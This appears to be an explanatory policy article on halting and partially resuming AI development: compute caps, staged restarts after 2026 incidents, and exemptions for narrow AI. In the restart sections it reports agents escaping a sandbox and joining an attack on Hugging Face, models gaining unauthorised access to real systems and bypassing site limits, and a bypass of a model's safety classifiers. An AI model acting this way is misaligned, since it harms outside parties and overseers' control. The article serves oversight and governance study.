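# Selective and partial resumption of AI development after a halt

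## What does it mean to restart AI development only in part?

Partial resumption of AI development means allowing some work on advanced AI to start again after a halt while the rest stays halted. A halt stops some or all of that work. A company can halt its own projects, a government can order a halt within its borders, and several governments can agree on one by treaty. Full resumption means that none of the halt's limits remain.

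Most proposals focus on the halt itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the mechanism for loosening or ending limits "has received little attention", although governments would want to understand that mechanism before signing an agreement.

### How companies make a frontier model, and where a halt can fall

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Making one takes roughly five stages, which overlap in practice.

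AI development starts with research. Engineers, and increasingly AI agents working for them, test model designs, data and training methods in small experiments, and the ideas that work go into the next large training run. That run is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, it predicts each next piece of text in a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, trainers reward the model for following instructions, solving hard problems, using software tools and refusing harmful requests. The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. The last is external deployment, when customers and the public get access to it.

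A compute cap is a legal upper limit on the size of a training run, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the run uses. The standard unit is the FLOP, which is one such operation. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would forbid training general models above 10^25 FLOP unless someone can guarantee their safety. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need about twelve days.

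Each of the five stages can stop while others continue. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a treaty regime in which states restrict research that would raise general-purpose capabilities. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027 at the earliest, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. During such a delay, a company can still use post-training to improve models it has already pretrained. Anthropic will also limit internal deployment by trying out a 14-day waiting period, during which its researchers may not use a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government that requires approval before public release limits external deployment, even if work inside the company continues.

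The stage of development that a halt covers strongly affects how much it slows progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran both of Anthropic's measures through a forecasting model of AI progress. The six-week pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, probably because research continues during the delay and the postponed run can begin with better methods. The 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid AI-driven progress, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from one group's model, and Lifland thinks the pretraining figure is slightly too low. The exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the two measures is wide enough that it would remain even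 if the estimates were off by a good deal.

Barnett gives a reason besides speed to distinguish between stages of development, which is that training is easier to monitor than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. An authority that stops a dangerous model before training has to watch only a small number of enormous data centres. If it acts only after training, it has to worry about every small cluster that could run a copy. The weights of the leading openly available models come to about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

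### Four ways to divide a restart

A government or company that wants to allow only some AI development to resume can set limits by the kind of system, who may do the work, the stage of the work, or its amount and speed.

A partial restart that permits only some kinds of AI system usually favours narrow ones, built for a single task or field. PauseAI's proposal does not restrict narrow systems, and the group gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example. A partial restart could also favour systems that answer questions but do not act on their own, or general models that lack certain hazardous capabilities.

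A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar shows how a restart might depend on who the developer is. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would stop development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Firms would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public. One company could therefore have permission while another with identical technology did not. A joint international project would go further by allowing only one developer.

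Barnett's regime sets different rules for training and use. States would prohibit training runs above a threshold, but people could keep using existing models because Barnett does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous. Hospitals and software firms would keep their current tools but could not expect better ones.

A compute cap divides development by amount. Finke describes the simplest way to reopen under one, which is to raise the cap a step when the parties meet an agreed condition, until it is too high to restrict anything. A cap slows progress without stopping it, because better data and better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g and the cap is C, then after t years the cap allows the capability that C × g^t would have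 allowed at the start. After two years, a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore be equivalent to an initial cap of 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the low estimate and 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the high one. These figures assume that research continues at its old pace, which is why Barnett's regime restricts research too. Because a fixed cap loosens as methods improve, a government that wants to hold capability steady has to keep lowering it.

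Speed limits control how quickly development proceeds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business-news item, OpenAI instead wants a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, adjusted as safety techniques mature.

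Real proposals combine these approaches. PauseAI's would exempt narrow systems, limit the size of general ones, and require an international agency to approve training and deployment separately. A fixed limit can become outdated, though. PauseAI set its limit in 2024 at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Today's frontier models are far beyond that level, so adopting the limit now would require a large rollback before development could resume.

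### Why anyone would stop halfway

The main argument against an indefinite full halt is that people would miss out on AI's benefits. Amodei, who began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, expects benefits ranging from medicine and science to poverty reduction (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists similar benefits and adds defence against cyberattacks. Amodei's company and OpenAI both make their money from AI, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence by itself. But supporters of a halt also acknowledge benefits. Casar, promoting the ban on superintelligence, stressed that the bill would not stop all AI systems and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". Finke observes that most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually because broad restrictions forgo benefits. Finke also assumes that governments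 negotiating such limits would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time.

A halt that allows no beneficial development to resume may also lose its supporters. Finke expects companies with money at stake to push hard to lift the limits, whether or not the danger has passed, and expects governments to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them no acceptable way out. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI and the political influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. American opinion does not yet show a loss of support for restrictions. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and reports that voters in November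 helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. But those Americans were judging an industry at full speed, and nobody has polled a country several years into a halt that is holding up a promising drug programme.

A full restart, by contrast, brings back the danger that caused the halt, unless someone has removed it in the meantime. The danger may even be greater than before. Finke warns that if developers expect limits to expire on a known date, they can spend the wait preparing a larger effort for the day after.

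The importance of a partial restart depends largely on how long safety work will take, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first and that careful developers can make the risks very small if they slow down enough. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If Amodei is right, delays of weeks or months may be enough and partial restarts matter little. On Lifland's view, the world would have to live under limits for years, and permitting some work would make them easier to bear. Lifland would halt AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. If China insisted on racing, Lifland's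 fallback would be to resume as slowly as possible without losing to it, which is also a partial restart because it limits the speed of development.

### What has stopped as of December 2026

Very little AI development has been halted. No law or treaty in force in early December 2026 stops a company from training a frontier model, and the halts that have happened were companies' own decisions.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, its second such halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October with its training environments disconnected from the internet (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). Anthropic is still delaying the training of its next generation of models, but its research continues. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For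 Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company first wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between what a model does and what its makers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Yicai reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company has not met its safety standard by January.

Calls to slow AI development are far more common than halts. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that has gathered 1,386 signatures. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the techniques and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the world may need to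 gain time and currently has no way to do so, but they did not ask anyone to stop. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have each unilaterally halted part of their work, but only for days or weeks.

Governments have not gone further. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September, is a one-page voluntary pact. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The accord provides for outside evaluators and board oversight but does not halt any development. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the same month to share information about AI dangers, and Trump then told reporters that the United States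 would not be "putting on brakes". The Sanders–Casar bill remains a proposal. Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Four questions for any option

One way to compare options for restarting AI development is to ask what each allows. A rule that permits only systems nobody wanted to build restores none of the benefits lost during a full halt.

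Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model helps avoid hasty judgments about what danger a partial restart would bring back. It covers models that could do catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A system can therefore look harmless in its intended use and still meet the definition.

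The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, so outside inspectors checking compliance need a way to tell the two apart without seeing everything else a company or an army does with its computers. If they can't, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let rival states confirm that they are off, which would also stop all the useful work those chips were doing.

If a partial restart turns out badly, a government can withdraw a licence or lower a cap, but it cannot recall a published training method or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett rates states' refusal of international verification as reversible, the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse, and both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

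## Has any AI halt been lifted in stages so far?

Yes, AI halts were lifted in stages several times in 2026, though each had lasted only a few weeks and covered a single company. In June, a US government order took two Anthropic models off the market, and a government request delayed an OpenAI model. From July onwards, both companies stopped parts of their own training and testing after their models broke into outsiders' computer systems, then resumed the work in stages.

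### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, these classifiers passed requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

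At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had shown the government a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Perez adds that the government has published neither the directive nor its legal basis.

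Anthropic complied but objected. It had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and found that other public models could produce the same results without a bypass. It argued that recalling every model with a flaw this narrow would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

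Anthropic's staff met officials in Washington the following Monday, according to *AI #173*, which the blogger thezvi published on the seventh day of the suspension. By then the government had made Fable 5's return conditional on Anthropic fixing the bypass. thezvi thought this was impossible, because a model that is good at securing software is also good at finding weak points in software. He put the chance of a return by 1 July at slightly under 50%.

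On Friday 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions no new evidence behind that approval. Mythos 5 was the less protected of the two versions, but officials let it back first, presumably because they knew who would be using it.

Restoring Fable 5 required a technical change. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

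It is hard to tell how much safer Fable 5 was when it came back. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in that report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both sets extraordinarily strong. If that is right, Fable 5 was not much more dangerous on 12 June than on 1 July, and the new classifier may have mattered mainly because it gave the government a reason to lift the suspension. But this account comes from Anthropic, whose product was suspended, and officials have not published their own findings. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,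 called the outcome a "fragile truce", which sounds more like a negotiated settlement than a passed safety test.

The settlement had drawbacks for Anthropic and its customers. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which partly supports thezvi's objection. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

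Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The June bypass would have scored low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute or prevented the suspension.

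### A delay by agreement

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was similarly delayed, but without a government order. On 26 June, the day the government let Mythos 5 return to some users, news broke that OpenAI was staggering GPT-5.6's release at the Trump administration's request. OpenAI released the model on 9 July. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest and says the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. The first were testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 with what is now CAISI.

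The government had no clear legal power to demand the delay. An executive order on AI from early June states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Yet the government's voluntary request held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days, not much less than the 19 days that the directive kept Fable 5 from users. The directive may have contributed to the voluntary delay, because OpenAI received the request while its main rival's newest models were still suspended, which must have made it harder to refuse.

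OpenAI later staggered a release by its own choice. In August it told the administration that it would delay its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying subscribers and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Selected organisations got Astra before the public did, just as they had received Mythos 5 before the public got the restored Fable 5.

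### Restarting training piece by piece

The June halts affected only the use of finished models, but OpenAI's staged restart in August also involved training. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Perez reports that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

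OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company lifted a halt in stages. OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error part of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work in the move to more secure computing environments.

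Some of the conditions were specific enough for an outsider to check. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. For its more capable models, OpenAI required automated monitoring of all RL training and tests that involved tools. The monitors alert staff to possible serious breaches, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the big RL run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

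OpenAI used small runs to gather evidence before allowing a large one, an approach that would suit a longer halt too. But the August restart lasted only weeks before OpenAI halted again in September. Before ending that second halt, OpenAI cut the training environments off from the internet, a stricter condition than it had set in August.

Anthropic's restart was also partial. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests run in outside organisations' environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused its riskier RL environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts. Some environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic also stopped and restarted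 its tests of hacking ability. Under the new rules, testers should first have the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access, to find any weaknesses before the real test.

Anthropic had already tried a version of this in April, when it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. The same could happen in any restart that depends on a company's own staff to approve each piece of work, especially if colleagues are waiting to resume it.

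Anthropic tightened its limits again in October. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, and that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The August rules for hacking tests had been less strict. They barred internet access by default but allowed exceptions after Anthropic and its outside testers had worked out whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that strayed beyond its task. It is unclear whether Anthropic has restored web access for its internal evaluations since October.

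### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic had planned to start its next pretraining run in November, but on the last day of that month Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. The company's current models are unaffected. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In Lifland's forecasting model, the delay itself has an effect of only two or three days, so the staff transfer could matter more.

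Amodei's announcement includes no measure of progress toward the delay's two goals, better security and better alignment. Whether the run starts in January depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic therefore sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, though it also has the most to gain from a favorable judgment.

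Outsiders have some view of the process. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but have access similar to an employee's. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says their role is to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They could expose a company that restarted without meeting its own standard, but Amodei does not say they have the power to stop it.

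A company can also drop a commitment of this kind. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February, as Axios noted in its August report on Astra.

Some observers doubt that the delay is hurting Anthropic much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. Neither offered evidence. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed nearly 16% higher on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

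Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind. The essay announcing the delay rejects a general halt, and he does not see the delay as a step towards one. In September he had written that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

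Amodei also thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn this from today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of the lower figure, so it is far too short if Amodei is right about how much time would help. A company acting alone could hardly wait much longer without falling behind its competitors.

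Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of OpenAI's halt in August that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not just wait for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that nothing guarantees labs will take that long. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's halts a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's January decision meets Toner's standard if the company is honest with itself, but not Adler's, because it covers only one company and its condition is too vague to verify.

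### Few rules say how a halt should end

These cases are weak evidence about what would happen after a long halt. The companies expected to resume within weeks and kept their staff, chips and model weights ready. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, so the public lost little while it waited. The summer's problems also had specific fixes, such as a new classifier or a better-sealed sandbox. If governments halted AI because nobody knew how to control more capable models, no such fix would be available, and deciding when to restart would be much harder.

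The cases are more useful on practical questions. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it has kept the weights to itself. It can also divide its work by user, computing job or training environment and release each part separately. A partial restart is therefore technically feasible for a company that wants one. The cases offer little help with enforcement because none involved a company trying to evade the limits.

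Existing rules do not help much either. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when the system may run again. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that a person can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar means, but provisions like this rarely specify who may use the button, or when. Perez's study concerns systems already in operation, so it does not show whether other laws could govern a halt to training.

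Lawmakers may have neglected restarts because stopping AI systems is still rare. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an exception. Perez calls it "a structured reopening that current AI-stop provisions almost entirely neglect". But the government negotiated that reopening with one company and never published its reasons, so the next official deciding whether a model can safely return will have little information beyond the company's account.

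## Can narrow, single-purpose AI be allowed while general AI stays halted?

In principle, narrow AI can be allowed while general AI stays halted. People who propose a halt usually allow narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans or predicts the shapes of proteins. Exempting these systems would preserve some of AI's benefits and spare officials from judging every harmless model separately. But officials would need a way to tell narrow systems from general ones, preferably before anyone trains them.

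Existing law is little help in separating narrow AI from general AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that there is no clear consensus even on what to call the two kinds of system. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), most legal definitions describe what a model produces, and few describe how broad its abilities are. Singapore's framework, for instance, covers a small tool that generates content but leaves out a broadly capable model that doesn't generate any.

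### Three ways to draw the line

Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose compute limits for this reason. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

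Compute is a poor measure of breadth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of narrow chess and weather models that use 10^24 FLOP. A developer can also add capability without a large new training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four ways to do it: heavy fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), using one model to train another, enlarging an existing model, and spending more computation on inference (running the model). These loopholes are becoming more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference. Yet none of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches any obligation to inference.

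Officials could instead judge whether a model is narrow by its field or its training data. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, using more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. Inspectors can look at data before training begins, and a model that has seen only DNA will not be able to write malicious software. But a field can be broad, and a model that excelled only at software engineering could still help build the next general model. A rule based on what the data mainly contain also lets a developer add a good deal of ordinary text.

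Testing the breadth of a model's skills comes closest to what people mean by "narrow". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the EU. Testers would score a model in four areas (attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning) and then combine the scores. The result depends on the formula. If a model scores 0.9 in one area and 0.1 in the other three, its ordinary average is 0.3, but its harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, is about 0.13. A regulator who wants to exempt specialist models should therefore prefer the harmonic mean. The paper compares several formulas but does not prescribe one or set a cutoff score.

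Tests like these need a finished model, so they come too late to prevent anyone from training a dangerous one. Developers who want the exemption would also have a reason to make their models score badly, for example by testing them without the tools that customers will later connect.

The European Commission combines all three approaches. It presumes that a model is general if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Language counts because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission then allows exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold is. Starting with a presumption and then making exceptions is sensible, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and they only determine which developers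 have duties such as documentation. Under a halt, misclassifying a model could end a useful project or allow a forbidden one.

### What the MIRI agreement would permit

A draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, but smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, so a lot of academic work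 could continue without approval.

These thresholds apply to narrow and general models alike, so narrowness matters only when a developer asks for special treatment. The agreement's technical body could authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out might allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out.

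The agreement's separate rules for research would restrict work on making general models more capable or cheaper to train, but encourage research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". Officials would have to interpret that phrase case by case. The permitted applications also include "scientific discovery", which could cover almost anything.

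People could keep using existing models, even very large ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and the weights of many are public, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. Developers could also train existing models further, but only with up to 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly 3% of the computation used to train the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). EU practice is much looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

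To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector would then check on site that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Both would have to approve the run in writing before training began, and either could demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

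A developer that gets no response therefore does not have approval. By contrast, *Article IV* of a related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the developer approval if the agency does not respond within 30 days. That protects applicants from an agency that ignores them, but if applications arrive faster than staff can read them, some runs will go ahead unexamined unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time. It can do this as often as it likes, although countries can appeal against excessive delays. In practice, then, the rule requires little more of the agency than periodic notices.

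The MIRI agreement lacks even that modest pressure, so an inspector could hold up a rival country's drug-discovery model indefinitely by not signing. Requiring explicit approval is safer for large or unusual runs, but it fits poorly with the aim of encouraging narrow research. A deadline for ruling on small runs with a clear medical or scientific purpose would serve that aim better.

### Two looser proposals

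PauseAI's proposed limits exempt narrow systems without defining them. The limits cover general models that are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, have more than 10^12 parameters (weights), or are likely to outperform GPT-4. A separate clause, which doesn't exempt narrow systems, would require an international agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, for example a billion parameters. Many scientific models are larger than that, so they might still need approval.

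Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, gives a fuller definition in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines a narrow system as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" that its developers specifically designed and trained it to do. He proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10^20 operations per second. Below those caps, the rules depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

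Aguirre would set no conditions on training a system that is strong in only one of the three qualities. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which matches experts at its task but is neither general nor autonomous. Releasing such a system might still require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. Developers of systems strong in two qualities would have to register their training, and would need a safety case and independent audits before release. For systems strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training.

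Narrow systems would also escape strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even without negligence. To qualify, the developer would have to convince an agency or accredited auditor that the system was narrow. This is better than PauseAI's undefined exemption, because the developer knows the most about the model and should have to prove that it is narrow. Aguirre also closes some loopholes in compute thresholds. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the computation that went into the original, and the total for a small model trained on a larger one's outputs includes the computation used to train the larger model.

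### Three models against the thresholds

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of DeepMind's model, trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Its training compute would be less than 10^22 FLOP even at the chips' top speed, and a realistic estimate is about 3 × 10^21. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the product of those two numbers, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

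Companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train frontier language models. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the largest biology runs at about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of frontier training, which implies about 10^26 FLOP for a frontier model, though the newest may have used more. The table shows how each proposal would treat a new model of the same kind and size.

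| Model | Training FLOP | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | Free | Exempt | No conditions on training |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Ban, unless it gets a carve-out | Below the 10^25 limit, but may need approval for its size | No conditions, or registration if it counts as general |
| Frontier language model | About 10^26 | Ban | Ban, unless someone can guarantee safety | Below the cap, but needs approval if strong in all three qualities |

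Evo 2 is the difficult case because it is limited to biology but fairly general within that field. The MIRI agreement would put it in the same category as frontier chatbots, although it cannot hold a conversation. It is not general under the EU's presumption, because it produces DNA sequences rather than language. One of its creators credits it with a "generalist understanding of the tree of life", according to AIwire's *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025), and its uses range from predicting disease-causing mutations to designing genetic code.

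The proposals also differ greatly in strictness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training compute, at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A threshold that allows today's narrow models may still rule out their successors. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for the largest specialised protein models. At those rates, training compute starting at 10^22 FLOP would reach 10^24 in about three and a half years for protein language models and six years for specialised protein models.

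### Narrow models can be dangerous too

A biological model can be narrow and still help someone design a pathogen. Some models predict a virus's transmissibility or drug resistance, which could help an attacker as well as a vaccine developer. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models, most of them released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models but only 1.4% of the others. Evo 2's developers left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of its training data. But when a model's weights are public, as Evo 2's are, users can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the right data.

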